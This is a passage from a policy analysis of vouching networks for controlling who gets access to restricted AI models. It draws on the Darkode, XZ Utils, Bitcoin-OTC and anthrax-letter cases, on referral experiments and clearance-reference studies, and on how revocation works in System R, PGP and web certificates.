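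Darkode's administrators knew that the forum's contents were being leaked. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), whose author was also inside the forum, describes a trap they set in 2013. They advertised a fake product and marked the page so that any leaked screenshot would reveal which account had taken it. The trap worked, but it also gave investigators clues about who reported to whom. A later administrator took control of all invitations and expelled anyone who seemed suspicious. These measures did not stop a researcher known as Xylitol, who told Milwaukee Magazine that he had broken into the accounts of individual members, all of whom had been properly sponsored, and leaked the forum's contents.

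The administrators also broke their own rules by admitting a well-known criminal called J.P. Morgan without the normal introduction. They did this because of his reputation elsewhere, despite other members' objections. He was what he appeared to be, but an impostor using someone else's reputation could have got in the same way. A developer might feel similar pressure to rush a famous scientist's application.

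In July 2015, authorities in 20 countries charged, arrested or searched 70 members and associates. The Justice Department doesn't explain how its agents joined the forum, so we can't tell whether they deceived a sponsor, recruited one or passed an interview. Other forums had stricter rules. According to Lusthaus, some required two sponsors with several years' membership, and could expel sponsors or make them compensate the victims of someone they had endorsed. High rank didn't guarantee loyalty either, since an FBI agent became an administrator of DarkMarket, an earlier forum.

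The Darkode case probably understates how well sponsorship would work among scientists. Darkode's members used pseudonyms and often knew one another only online, whereas two virologists may have worked in the same laboratory for years. The police could also offer an arrested member a lighter sentence in return for help. Few attackers have that kind of leverage, although an intelligence service can threaten a researcher's family or career.

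### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

The attacker in the XZ Utils case gained trust by working on the project rather than by being invited. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program that many versions of Linux depend on. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, mostly alone and unpaid. The project had no formal admission rule, so whoever Collin trusted could become a maintainer.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan won that trust. Tan sent a harmless improvement in October 2021 and several more over the following months. From April 2022, two other people complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow, and one called for a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had limited capacity and that the project was a hobby. By the end of June he was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

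Tan could change the code directly by 30 December 2022, 14 months after first contributing to it. Tan then waited almost another 14 months before adding a backdoor, a hidden way into computers running the software, in February 2024.

The people who complained were probably invented, which would make them Sybil accounts. Many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen databases. A trust metric would not have counted their complaints as vouches for Tan, but the complaints made Collin feel that he was failing his users and that Tan was the obvious remedy. A developer that limited vouches from new accounts would not prevent this kind of pressure, because the only vouch came from Collin, who was honest but deceived, like the endorsers Levien and Aiken describe.

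The warning signs were much harder to see at the time than they are now, because impatient users and helpful newcomers are both common in free software. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that most of Tan's contributions were legitimate and remain in the program. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, found that Tan mostly wrote code in 2022 and took over most of the maintenance in 2023, including translations and the tools that build the software. A conscientious maintainer gradually taking over from a tired one would follow the same pattern.

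Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft who had no part in the project, found the backdoor on 28 March 2024 while investigating why logging in to a computer took more processing power than it should. Przymus and Durieux attribute the discovery partly to luck. Automated tests had shown errors earlier in March, but Tan supplied a misleading fix. Debian and Fedora had already included the compromised version in test releases, and Debian stopped its build machines as a precaution. The backdoor could have exposed a great many servers, but its early discovery prevented widespread harm.

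Debian vets its own developers carefully, but in this case it accepted software from a project where one overworked person decided whom to trust. Projects that share lists of trusted contributors have the same weakness.

The case also shows the limit of Enrico Zini's preference for long collaboration over a quick look at a passport, because whoever ran Tan's account put in 14 months of useful work. That work was strong evidence of competence but almost no evidence of intent, because an attacker who wanted the position would have done the same.

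An identity check might have helped. Collin knew Tan only as a name and an email address, so the attacker never had to prove their identity, and investigators had no verified name to pursue. A state could have supplied a real person with a real passport, but that person would have risked prosecution.

Requiring a second reviewer would also have made the attack harder. The Intercept (2024) reports that co-maintainer status let Tan add code without anyone's approval. Participants at an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) discussed having two people review each change and warned against relying on a single reviewer. They also said it is very hard to judge intent from one change, because a harmful one can look like an honest mistake.

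### Ratings on Bitcoin-OTC

Bitcoin-OTC was a network where people traded bitcoin directly with strangers. Anyone could take part, so members relied on ratings instead of admission rules. Members scored one another from −10 to +10. The guidelines suggested +1 after a first good trade and reserved +10 for close friends and associates known in person. The Bitcoin Wiki's *Bitcoin OTC* defines −10 as a rating for a fraudster who took payment and disappeared.

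Members could look up the sum of all ratings for a person, or a second figure that counted only ratings from people they had rated. The second figure resembles the better trust metrics. If you had given Rosa a 3 and Rosa had given Tom a 10, her rating would add only 3 to the second figure you saw for Tom. A hundred fake accounts praising Tom would add nothing to it, because you had not rated any of them.

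Bertazzi, Huet and colleagues (2018), in *The anatomy of a Web of Trust*, analysed 35,795 ratings among 5,878 users from 2011 to 2017. About 10% were negative, and the most common negative score was −10. Users with the most positive ratings also received several negative ones. Some of those complaints may concern fraud by members who had first earned a good name, but the ratings are not enough to confirm this. Popular members traded more, so they had more chances for disputes, and Bertazzi and colleagues think that some users retaliated against bad ratings with their own.

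The clearest cheats in the data had little reputation to lose. They seem to have arrived, defrauded one or more people and disappeared. A good rating therefore probably gave some protection against the fraud that took the least effort. The data doesn't include the size of each trade, so it can't show whether the rarer betrayals by trusted members cost more in total. It also doesn't show how long a cheat typically spent building trust. Victims raised the alarm after they had lost their money.

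Members also gave high ratings more freely than the guidelines advised, sometimes after a single trade. Ratings above +1 were more clustered among people who had also rated one another than ratings of +1 were, with average clustering of 0.063 and 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bertazzi and colleagues suggest that people trusted somebody partly because their friends did. If a biologist vouches for an applicant because a respected colleague already has, the developer will count two vouches that rest on one person's judgement.

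*Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) added eight kinds of simulated attack to the Bitcoin-OTC data to test whether software could spot dishonest raters. The best method accumulates evidence about each account and flags it once the total passes a threshold. It averaged 0.749, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.949 against attackers who always lied, but only 0.685 against those who behaved strategically. On labels drawn from the network's real history, it scored 0.999. Software can evidently reproduce a community's existing opinion much more easily than it can find an attacker who is trying to look normal.

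### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1980. Ivins held a security clearance, was a respected expert on anthrax vaccines, and helped the FBI analyse evidence. He died by suicide in July 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so the case never went to trial.

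Ivins's guilt remains in dispute. The FBI relied partly on genetic tests that linked the spores in the letters to a flask in his care. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (2011) found the genetic results consistent with that link, but concluded that the science alone could not settle where the spores came from. The Justice Department answered that it had other evidence, such as Ivins's unusual late-night hours in the laboratory. Several former colleagues still doubted that he could have prepared the material there without anyone noticing.

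A separate group, the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, studied Ivins's sealed psychiatric records, and its report became public in March 2011. The panel thought the records supported the FBI's conclusion. It also found that before the Army hired him, he had a serious psychiatric history, including break-ins connected with an obsession with a student sorority. The panel judged that this history would have disqualified him from a clearance, and that the Army could have learned much of it by following up on his medical records.

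Ivins was already the suspect when the panel began, and he had died and could not respond. The panel's chairman had also long advised the FBI, so its view of Ivins's guilt deserves caution. Its criticism of the vetting depends less on whether he was guilty. Even if Ivins was innocent, he worked with anthrax for more than twenty years despite a history that should have disqualified him under the Army's own rules.

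In 2000, Ivins wrote to a former co-worker about paranoid and delusional thoughts, and a counsellor was alarmed enough by what he said to contact the police. But the co-worker was a friend, and the counsellor had no role in deciding who could handle anthrax. The laboratory's managers saw him as a productive scientist with an odd manner. A vouching network would need a way for people who never vouched for a member to report concerns about that member to the developer.

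A developer that considers applicants' psychiatric history would need to do so fairly. Most people with a psychiatric illness never harm anyone. If a developer refused everybody who had been in treatment, it would turn away many legitimate researchers and give other researchers a reason to avoid treatment.

### Personnel checks in the select agent programme

The letters led Congress to require checks on individuals as well as laboratories. The FBI now checks each person against criminal, immigration and terrorism databases under the Federal Select Agent Program, which Feldman and colleagues cite as a model for vouching by institutions. The law excludes, among others, people convicted of serious crimes, fugitives, users of illegal drugs and people whom a court has committed to a mental institution.

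This document check is thorough, but it finds only what officials have already recorded. It became compulsory in 2003 and evidently didn't exclude Ivins, who went on working with anthrax for several years afterward. He had no criminal conviction and had sought treatment voluntarily.

After the FBI named Ivins, the government asked whether it should examine scientists' character and mental stability more closely, as the armed forces do for people who handle nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that could be misused, recommended against a new national programme for this. It found little evidence that such programmes identify dangerous insiders, and feared that the burden would drive good scientists out of the field. It preferred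 to strengthen what it called a culture of responsibility, in which laboratory leaders know their staff, and colleagues report worrying behaviour.

The government went somewhat further in 2012. Institutions must now assess people's suitability before giving them access to the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, and keep assessing them afterwards. They must also have procedures for scientists to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues.

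Colleagues can report changes that a voucher could not have predicted years earlier, such as a scientist becoming angry, isolated or desperate for money. But a report can end a friend's career, and the colleague who makes it may have to keep working in the same room. The board based its advice on expert judgement and consultation rather than a trial, so there is no measured estimate of how many dangerous or harmless people colleagues would report.

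### Whether colleagues know better than documents

The usual argument for vouching is that colleagues know things about an applicant that a passport doesn't show. The four cases support this argument as it applies to competence. Collin was right that Tan could maintain the software, and the Army's scientists were right that Ivins understood anthrax. Darkode's members presumably judged technical skill well too, since they bought and sold the products of that skill.

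The case for relying on colleagues to judge intent is much weaker. Collin worked with Tan for more than two years, and Ivins's colleagues had known him for far longer. In both cases, they saw someone who did useful work almost every day. More time together doesn't help much if the person has nothing to hide until the attack, or hides it well, and it may even make people slower to suspect a friend.

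On Darkode, the FBI could find Placek at his parents' house because he had registered his payment accounts under his own name. Identity documents would not have revealed his intent any more than vouches did, but a real name made him easier to find. This is a good reason for an AI developer to keep identity checks even if it also collects vouches.

Colleagues could be more useful if the developer asked them about facts instead of character. Someone asked "Do you trust this person?" may say yes just to be friendly. The developer could instead ask whether they had met the applicant in person, who had asked them to vouch, and whether anyone had pressed for a quick decision. Collin's answers would have shown that he knew Tan only online and that strangers had campaigned for Tan's promotion. A reviewer might still have approved Tan, but would have had something specific to investigate.

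None of these cases shows how often vouching fails. People remember XZ Utils because the newcomer was hostile, but they rarely document the many projects in which a tired maintainer found an honest successor. Known cases could also understate the failure rate, because Freund found the backdoor partly by luck and other hostile maintainers may have escaped notice. Darkode's records show which applicants its members rejected, but not how many of those were police. Bitcoin-OTC has ratings for its whole membership, but they only give a rate of complaints, not of fraud.

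Hostile insiders are probably rare, which makes any method of finding them hard to test. Suppose one in 10,000 cleared scientists is dangerous, and colleagues would report nine out of ten dangerous people but also 1% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 scientists, they would report about 100 harmless people and probably the one dangerous person. An institution could investigate these reports discreetly, but dismissing everyone named in them would be very unfair. It might also wait decades for a single real case, so it would struggle to check whether the assumed nine in ten was even roughly right.

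## Experiments on what a referral or reference is worth

Unlike case histories, experiments can measure how often endorsers judge well. Economists have run them in lending and hiring, where failure is common and easy to see, and have used lotteries to vary what endorsers stood to gain. Other researchers have compared references with students' later results, or with what a security investigation found by other means. These studies test whether endorsers know anything that documents don't show, and whether a personal stake makes them more careful. One of the experiments also measured whom endorsers leave out.

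### Choosing a borrower and pressing one to repay

Borrowers may be more likely to repay a loan when their friends have a financial stake in it, either because the friends recommend more reliable people or because they press the people they recommended to repay. Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015), in *Referrals*, found a way to measure the two effects separately.

The experiment took place at Opportunity Finance South Africa, which made small loans without collateral, averaging about 3,500 rand (US$400), to people with steady jobs in KwaZulu-Natal. Between February 2008 and July 2009, the company gave 4,408 approved borrowers one referral card each to pass to someone they knew. A lottery determined how each borrower could earn a reward of 100 rand, about a day's wage. Some would receive it if the company approved that person's loan. The others would receive it only if that person repaid on time,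 so they had a reason to choose carefully.

After approving the friend, the company held a second lottery and phoned the referrer. Half of those waiting for a repayment bonus got their money immediately, which removed their financial reason to press the friend to repay. Half of those with an approval bonus learned that they would get another 100 rand if the friend repaid. They now had a reason to press someone they had chosen without repayment in mind.

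In all, 430 friends applied and 245 got loans. The company later gave up on collecting the following shares:

| What the card promised a bonus for | Did the referrer still gain from repayment after the phone call? | Loans written off |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | No | 15.5% |
| Repayment | No | 18.8% |
| Approval | Yes | 4.7% |
| Repayment | Yes | 9.2% |

A continuing stake in repayment cut write-offs by about ten percentage points, whatever the card had promised. Loans to friends chosen with repayment in mind did about four points worse, but with so few loans the difference could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a four-point improvement to a twelve-point deterioration.

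The referrers do seem to have tried to choose well. Those whose cards promised a bonus for repayment referred fewer relatives and more people from work or church. The company also approved 55% of friends who came with a card, compared with 23% of people who walked in without one. Bryan and colleagues suggest that referrers may have known who was creditworthy, but that the company could already see this from credit scores. Another possibility is that approved borrowers have friends with similar scores.

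An AI developer that already checks passports, employers and publications is in much the same position as this lender, so a vouch helps it choose only if the endorser knows something these checks miss. The South African result is discouraging on this point but not conclusive, and Bryan and colleagues expect that referrals might do more for a lender without good credit records.

Pressure worked because the borrower had to do something visible by a known date. Endorsers could nag a colleague to replace API keys every week or to stop sharing a login, which might prevent some account theft. But they can't press someone to abandon a plan they don't know about.

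### Skilled referrers in Kolkata

Some referrers in Kolkata did know something useful. For *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, Beaman and Magruder (2012) recruited 561 men door to door between February and June 2009 for a short job arranging coloured squares according to logical rules. The job paid 135 rupees, more than a typical day's income. Each man could then earn a fee by bringing back a male friend or relative who would be good at the same puzzles.

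A lottery assigned the men to five kinds of fee. Three groups would get a fixed 60, 80 or 110 rupees. The other two would get 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or 50 rupees, depending on how well the recruit did. After the recruits arrived, but before they started work, the researchers announced that referrers in the bonus groups would get the full bonus however the recruit did. Referrers then had nothing to gain by paying a recruit to try harder, so a difference between the groups should come from their choice of recruit.

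About 72% of the men brought a recruit. On average, the bonuses didn't produce better recruits, but men who had done well at the puzzles brought better ones when they could earn the larger bonus. For each standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) that a referrer scored higher, the larger bonus added about 0.37 standard deviations to his recruit's score. The smaller bonus had no clear effect, and with a fixed fee the skilled men's recruits were hardly better than anyone else's.

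Beaman and Magruder also asked referrers how many of the four puzzles their recruits would solve. The average guess was 3.5. Recruits whom skilled referrers expected to solve all four scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than those they expected to solve none. Less skilled referrers' guesses did not predict performance. The skilled referrers' advantage remained after the researchers allowed for the recruits' age, education, occupation, income and scores on two standard tests, so an employer could not easily have replaced these referrers with a CV and a test result.

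The larger bonus also raised the share of referrers who brought a co-worker by about eight percentage points and lowered the share who brought a relative by about seven. Without the larger bonus, many referrers seem to have chosen somebody as a favour.

A vouching network could apply both findings. A vouch should count for more when the endorser does the same kind of work as the applicant, so a virologist's opinion of another virologist should outweigh a famous chemist's. Even a well-informed endorser may recommend a friend over a better candidate unless the endorser has a stake in the choice.

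However, the Kolkata men were judging skill, and those who could recognise it were skilled themselves. Honest researchers have no obvious equivalent advantage in recognising harmful intent, since they have no practice at planning attacks. The contrast with South Africa fits the pattern in the XZ Utils and Ivins cases, where colleagues judged competence much better than intent. But the two experiments offer only modest support for that pattern, because they involved different people, tasks and bonuses, and because repayment depends on luck as well as character.

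### What letters of recommendation predict

When scientists write a recommendation letter for a student, they are already doing something close to vouching. *A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) pooled earlier studies and found that stronger letters generally went with better performance, but only weakly. A psychologist's summary of the results, NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014), reports that letters usually added little to what test scores and grades already predicted. The estimates are rough because no analysis drew on more than 16 studies and most drew on five or six.

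Recommendation letters did add some information about who would finish a degree, which depends heavily on motivation. This is mildly encouraging because motivation is closer than a test score to what an AI developer wants to know, although a determined attacker is highly motivated too.

One reason for the weak results is that nearly everyone gets praised. Applicants choose who writes for them, and people who could write only a lukewarm letter often decline. *What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* (2014) compared the letters of 81 honours graduates and 81 graduates with the lowest grades at a US military medical school. The coders didn't know which group a student belonged to. Few features of the letters distinguished the groups, but honours graduates were more likely to have a letter from an employer or supervisor, or one that called them the best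 among their peers. The bottom group was more likely to have letters with less than positive comments.

An access form should therefore make reservations easy to express, for example by asking endorsers what they would want the developer to watch. NeoAcademic recommends scoring each letter and averaging the scores with the other evidence. This makes sense for university admissions, but an average could hide the one serious reservation that a developer most needs to see.

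Letters look more useful in some settings. Hall and colleagues (2017) studied biomedical doctoral students who entered the University of North Carolina from 2008 to 2010. Test scores, grades, previous research experience and interview ratings did not correlate with how productive the students became, but their letter writers' ratings did. The comparison covers only students who enrolled, and the university may have admitted few applicants with poor scores, which would make scores look less informative than they are. Still, a supervisor who has watched a student in the laboratory plausibly knows more about that student's research than an interviewer does.

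In *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022) examined admissions to economics doctorates from 2013 to 2019 and found that referees who wrote several letters gave more informative assessments than those who wrote only one. A likely reason is that readers can compare a regular referee's letters with one another, and that the referee wants them to believe the next one. This favours a network with a stable group of endorsers over one in which most people vouch once.

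### What references reveal about hidden problems

Security clearance checks use references for something closer to screening for misuse, because applicants may have problems they want to conceal. The US Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has studied which sources reveal these problems.

Carney (1996), in *SSBI Source Yield*, analysed 1,028 first-time investigations at four agencies, including the CIA. Each case involved at least one known problem, such as debt, heavy drinking, drug use or foreign ties. In 81% of cases, the applicants had disclosed the problem themselves, on a questionnaire or in an interview. Other sources were less productive at finding what applicants had left out:

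| Source | Cases in which investigators used it | Share of those cases in which it revealed a problem the applicant hadn't disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Former spouse | 163 | 12.3% |
| Financial records | 987 | 7.2% |
| Interviews at a workplace | 1,005 | 5.6% |
| References the investigator found | 963 | 4.2% |
| References the applicant listed | 928 | 3.2% |
| Neighbours | 983 | 2.3% |

References whom the applicant listed did slightly worse than those the investigator found, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Interviews at work did better than either, and financial records did better still. Former spouses did best by a wide margin, presumably because they know the applicant well and feel little need to be kind. An AI developer can't reasonably interview former spouses, but it could ask for the name of a current supervisor instead of letting applicants choose only friends.

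Carney studied only cases in which some source had found a problem, so these percentages don't measure how often references catch a dangerous person. The sample leaves out anyone whom every source missed. It also can't show how often references raise false alarms.

*Implementation of a Two-Phase SSBI-PR at DSS* (Kramer, Crawford and Richmond, 2005) describes a later PERSEREC test of what happens when investigators skip references. In 2003, when the Defense Security Service rechecked people who already had clearances, it interviewed references and neighbours only if another source had raised a concern. PERSEREC then had it conduct the missing interviews for a random sample of 391 cases that had closed without them. The interviews turned up relevant information in four cases, all of it minor. Skipping them had saved about 22% of the resources needed for the rechecks.

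An earlier PERSEREC review of 4,721 such rechecks supports the same conclusion. The questionnaire, employee interview and credit report together flagged 92% to 100% of the cases in which an agency took action, depending on the agency. If a developer already has a good interview and good records, a character reference will rarely add new information.

References could still help against rare threats. Finding nothing serious in 391 cases is compatible with a true rate as high as almost eight in 1,000, far above any plausible share of spies. A spy whose friends suspect nothing would look the same in this study as a loyal employee. The trial dropped only references, neighbours and residence records, so its results don't count against asking people at work.

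The United States has since moved towards checking cleared employees continuously. According to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board for people with clearances, employees enrolled in a continuous vetting programme now meet the requirement for periodic rechecks. Developers already monitor their members in a similar way.

### Whom referrers leave out

Endorsers affect who gets access both by recommending people and by never thinking of others. *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* (Beaman, Keleher and Magruder, 2018) measured this in Malawi's two main cities in mid-2011, when the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action was recruiting interviewers for its surveys. Posters attracted 816 applicants, 38% of them women. After taking the recruitment tests, each applicant received a letter inviting them to refer someone else.

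A lottery decided whether the applicant was asked in the letter to refer a man, a woman or a person of either sex. A separate lottery decided whether the applicant would earn a fixed fee or a smaller fee with a bonus if the referral qualified. The smaller fee and the bonus together came to about a day's wage.

When applicants could refer anyone, only 30% of the people they referred were women. Female applicants referred women 43% of the time, but male applicants did so 23% of the time. The men knew suitable women, since those who had to refer a woman were as likely to refer someone as those who had to refer a man, and the women they referred qualified about as often.

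The bonus didn't correct the imbalance. Among men who could refer anyone, 21% referred a woman with a bonus for a qualified candidate, compared with 23% with a fixed fee. When men had to refer other men, the bonus raised the share of candidates who qualified by about 20 percentage points. It brought no such improvement when they had to refer women or could refer anyone.

If a network began with these applicants and each new group of members referred people in the same proportions, the share of women would fall from 38% to about 31% in the first round and then settle near 29%. Most of the decline would happen immediately, so a developer that waited for the network to mature before checking its composition would miss the best time to act.

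Beaman and colleagues point out that their referrers were applying for the same jobs and might not have wanted strong competitors. They found no sign that emphasising the competition made people refer weaker candidates, although that estimate is imprecise. Access to an AI model has no fixed number of places, so endorsers should be more willing to vouch for strong candidates, but scientists still compete to publish first.

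In Malawi, asking directly for referrals of women worked. A developer could reserve some of each member's vouches for people outside the member's institution or country, though this would help less if members know no such people. *The Formation of Job Referral Networks* found that many people in a town in northern Ethiopia had no access to the contacts through which others hear about work. Its experiment, adapted from the one in Kolkata, broadly supported the idea that people choose their contacts strategically, so suitable incentives might make such networks more inclusive. But rewarding members for vouching for outsiders would also help impostors, who will often pose as outsiders nobody knows.

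Bai and colleagues studied economics admissions, a setting closer to science. They found that the referees who wrote the most informative letters were highly ranked and scarce. A degree from one of a small group of elite American universities counted for more than an applicant's individual scores. A capable student from another university could therefore lack both an elite degree and a referee whose letters admissions committees knew how to interpret. The applicants were prospective students, so the study doesn't measure how established scientists would fare.

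### Independent researchers and affiliation rules

Affiliation rules and vouching exclude partly different groups. Under affiliation rules, Anthropic and OpenAI generally exclude independent researchers from their upper security tiers. Vouching could admit some of these researchers, but it could also refuse scientists with genuine documents and no contacts in the network.

The number of legitimate applicants a developer refuses depends heavily on whether it adds vouches to its existing rules or accepts them as an alternative. Suppose that of 100 legitimate applicants, 80 work for a recognised organisation, 70 can find two endorsers, and 60 meet both conditions. The developer would refuse 20 of them if it required only affiliation, 30 if it required only endorsements, 40 if it required both, and ten if it accepted either.

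Accepting either a vouch or an employer check creates a risk, because an attacker can choose whichever route is easier. A developer could limit that risk by keeping identity checks for everyone and letting vouches replace only the employer check. It could also give people admitted through vouches narrower permissions at first. Vouching would still help some independent researchers more than others, since people who work alone often have fewer close colleagues to ask.

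### Why default is easier to predict than misuse

Failures were common enough to measure in the loan and puzzle experiments. When South African referrers had no stake in repayment, about one in five of the friends they referred still owed money on the due date. Misuse of a restricted model should be far rarer, and an endorser may never hear about it. Someone who vouches for ten colleagues over a career will probably never see one of them become an attacker, and so can't learn from experience what to look for.

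A personal stake also has less effect when hostile applicants are rare. In South Africa, a referrer with 100 rand at stake and a one-in-five chance of losing it faced an expected loss of about 20 rand, or a fifth of a day's wage. If one applicant in 10,000 is hostile and an endorser would lose $1,000 for admitting one, an endorser who vouches carelessly loses an average of ten cents per applicant. Some endorsers would worry more than such a small expected loss warrants, especially if they could lose their own access, but others would vouch for someone to avoid an awkward conversation.

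A direct experiment on misuse is impractical for the same reason. A developer would need roughly 470,000 researchers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that vouching had halved a misuse rate of one in 10,000.

The findings on exclusion carry over more easily, because they don't depend on what happens after admission. A developer can see whether people recommend those who resemble them as soon as they make their recommendations. It could compare the sex, country and type of employer of people who get vouches with those of all applicants, and would have useful figures within months.

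It could also test endorsers on lapses common enough to measure, such as sharing a login or ignoring a security deadline. Following the South African design, it could promise some endorsers extra vouches if their newcomer keeps to the rules for six months, then add or remove that reward by lottery after the newcomer is admitted. This would show whether endorsers choose careful people or only remind them to be careful.

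Neither test involves an applicant who is trying to deceive the endorser. To test this, the authorised testers who could probe a company's identity checks could also ask members for vouches, provided the members had given general consent in advance. The share of members who vouched would estimate how easily an impostor can obtain an attack edge. A few hundred requests would give a usable figure, because the developer would supply the hostile applicants instead of waiting for real ones.

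## Withdrawing a vouch and its consequences

Endorsers will sometimes be wrong, so a vouching network needs rules for what happens when somebody finds out. The endorser can withdraw the vouch, the developer can cut off the user, or the developer can cut off everyone who got in through that user.

Withdrawing a vouch, cutting off a user, and cutting off everyone who came in through that user don't have to happen together. A supervisor may withdraw a vouch because a student has moved to another laboratory, and the developer may do nothing if the student has other endorsers. The developer may also cut someone off because of what they asked the model to do, even if all their endorsers still believe in them. Cutting off everyone who came in through a user is the most drastic of the three acts, since it removes people nobody has complained about.

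Database designers faced this problem in the 1970s. Someone who creates a table can let colleagues read it and can also let them pass that permission on, which produces chains much like endorsement chains. In System R, an IBM database, revoking a permission also revoked the permissions that depended on it, as Griffiths and Wade described in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*. Later designers added a milder revocation that leaves those permissions in place. An employee who changes jobs has usually done nothing wrong, so there is no reason to undo the permissions they gave others.

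### One exposed member and thirty others

Suppose a developer discovers that a member, Karl, has been using a biology model to plan an attack. Karl vouched for six people, who each vouched for four more, so 30 people got in through him. The network requires one valid vouch. Two of the six, Lin and Marta, also have a vouch from a member unconnected with Karl. Their eight recruits have no other vouches, but six of the other 16 recruits do. Karl loses his access whatever the rule, and the other 30 fare as follows:

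| Response | Keep access at first | Lose access at first | Reviews by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cascade | 0 | 30 | None |
| Re-check everyone | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Re-check in stages | 30 | 0 | 6, plus 4 for each of the six who fails |
| Tolerate anyone with another chain to a seed | 16 | 14 | None |
| The same, but taking dates into account as System R did | 12 | 18 | None |

Suppose also that Marta is Karl's accomplice and her four recruits are false accounts, while the other 25 people are honest. A full cascade removes all five hostile accounts but wrongly denies access to 25 honest researchers. Re-checking in stages takes ten reviews and harms no honest member, provided the reviewer recognizes Marta as an accomplice. Otherwise, all five hostile accounts stay.

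Tolerance also leaves all five in place, because Marta deceived a second endorser. The rule favours people who have prepared for an investigation, since an accomplice who expects trouble has good reason to collect a spare vouch, but an honest doctoral student may never think of it.

Dates change the result because Marta vouched for her four recruits in May, when Karl's vouch was the only one she had, and didn't get her outside vouch until September. System R's method would therefore cancel her May vouches. She would keep her own access, but her recruits would lose theirs. Lin got her outside vouch before she vouched for anyone, so her recruits would keep their access.

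This rule makes sense for database permissions, since someone without a permission has nothing to pass on, but it suits vouches less well. Marta can vouch for the same four accounts again the next morning, so the rule hardly slows her down, and an honest member in her position would have to repeat her vouches for no benefit.

Knowing when Karl became dangerous would be more useful. If a thief took over his account on 1 June and only one of his six vouches was made after that, the developer needs to check only the person vouched for and their four recruits. If Karl was hostile from the start, all six vouches are suspect. If he was an insider who turned hostile at some point, the developer may never learn when.

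The developer also has to check where the remaining vouches come from. Suppose three of the six had vouched for one another. Each would still have two vouches after Karl's removal, but no chain would connect any of them to a seed. A rule that only counted vouches would let them stay, so the developer should rerun its trust metric from the seeds without Karl. Even a chain to a seed is weaker than it looks if Karl introduced Lin to her second endorser and that endorser relied on his opinion.

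Requiring more endorsers can make the damage worse. Suppose the network requires two vouches and all 30 people got in with exactly two, one from Karl's chain and one from outside it. When Karl is removed, the six people he vouched for are left with one vouch each and lose access. Their recruits then drop to one vouch too, so all 30 lose access, although each still has an independent endorser. If everyone had a third vouch from outside the chain, none of them would lose access.

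A developer could soften this by giving people a month to find a replacement endorser. For cases like Karl's, re-checking in stages seems the best of these rules, and the developer would move the six to a lower access tier until their reviews are finished. Anthropic already reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a member's access.

Current programmes also have a short cascade, because everyone at an approved company depends on the company's approval. In Anthropic's developer console, even exceeding a tier's limit on users suspends the reduced safeguards for the whole organisation until it is back within the limit. An administrator can fix that quickly by removing a user, but a company that lost its approval because of one dishonest employee would have no such quick fix.

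### Revocations that nobody checked

A revocation works only if it reaches the people who rely on the vouch. If someone else obtains a PGP user's private key, the user can publish a revocation certificate, a signed statement that nobody should use the key any more. But correspondents keep their own copies of the user's public key, and their software accepts those copies until they refresh them and receive the certificate.

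In the draft technical standard *Revocation in OpenPGP*, Gillmor (2023) calls PGP's revocation mechanisms imperfect and not fully understood, and warns that some older ones don't work at all in certain contexts. There seems to be no published count of how many users have missed a revocation.

The defence against the 2019 keyserver flooding made it harder to inform users that a vouch had been withdrawn. Withdrawing a signature from someone else's key creates another third-party signature, and the newer server doesn't distribute those. A user who already has the original signature may therefore never receive the withdrawal.

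On the web, researchers have measured how often revocation fails. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls the site. If a thief copies the site's secret key, the owner should ask the authority to revoke the certificate, the authority should publish the revocation, and visitors' browsers should look for it. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) examined all three steps in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*.

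Liu and colleagues collected about 5.07 million valid certificates from 74 scans of the internet between October 2013 and March 2015. By the end, certificate authorities had revoked more than 8% of those that hadn't expired. Most of these revocations followed Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 that let attackers read secret keys from web servers. Before Heartbleed, the share was a little over 1%. They cite earlier research which found that only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked a certificate had done so a month after the flaw was announced.

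Browsers often accepted revoked certificates. Liu and colleagues ran 244 test cases on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No mobile browser checked for revocation. On desktop computers, every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a site's certificate if it couldn't find out whether the authority had revoked it. This keeps pages loading when an authority's server is down, but it also lets an attacker on the same wireless network block the check and keep using a stolen key. Chrome also used a list that Google compiled, but it contained only 0.35% of all revocations.

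To check whether a typical certificate had been revoked using the authority's full list, a browser had to download 51 kilobytes, and the longest list was 76 megabytes. A query about a single certificate was much smaller, but it delayed the page and revealed to the authority which site the user was visiting. Liu and colleagues describe a standoff in which site owners saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked, and browser makers saw little point in checking because owners rarely revoked.

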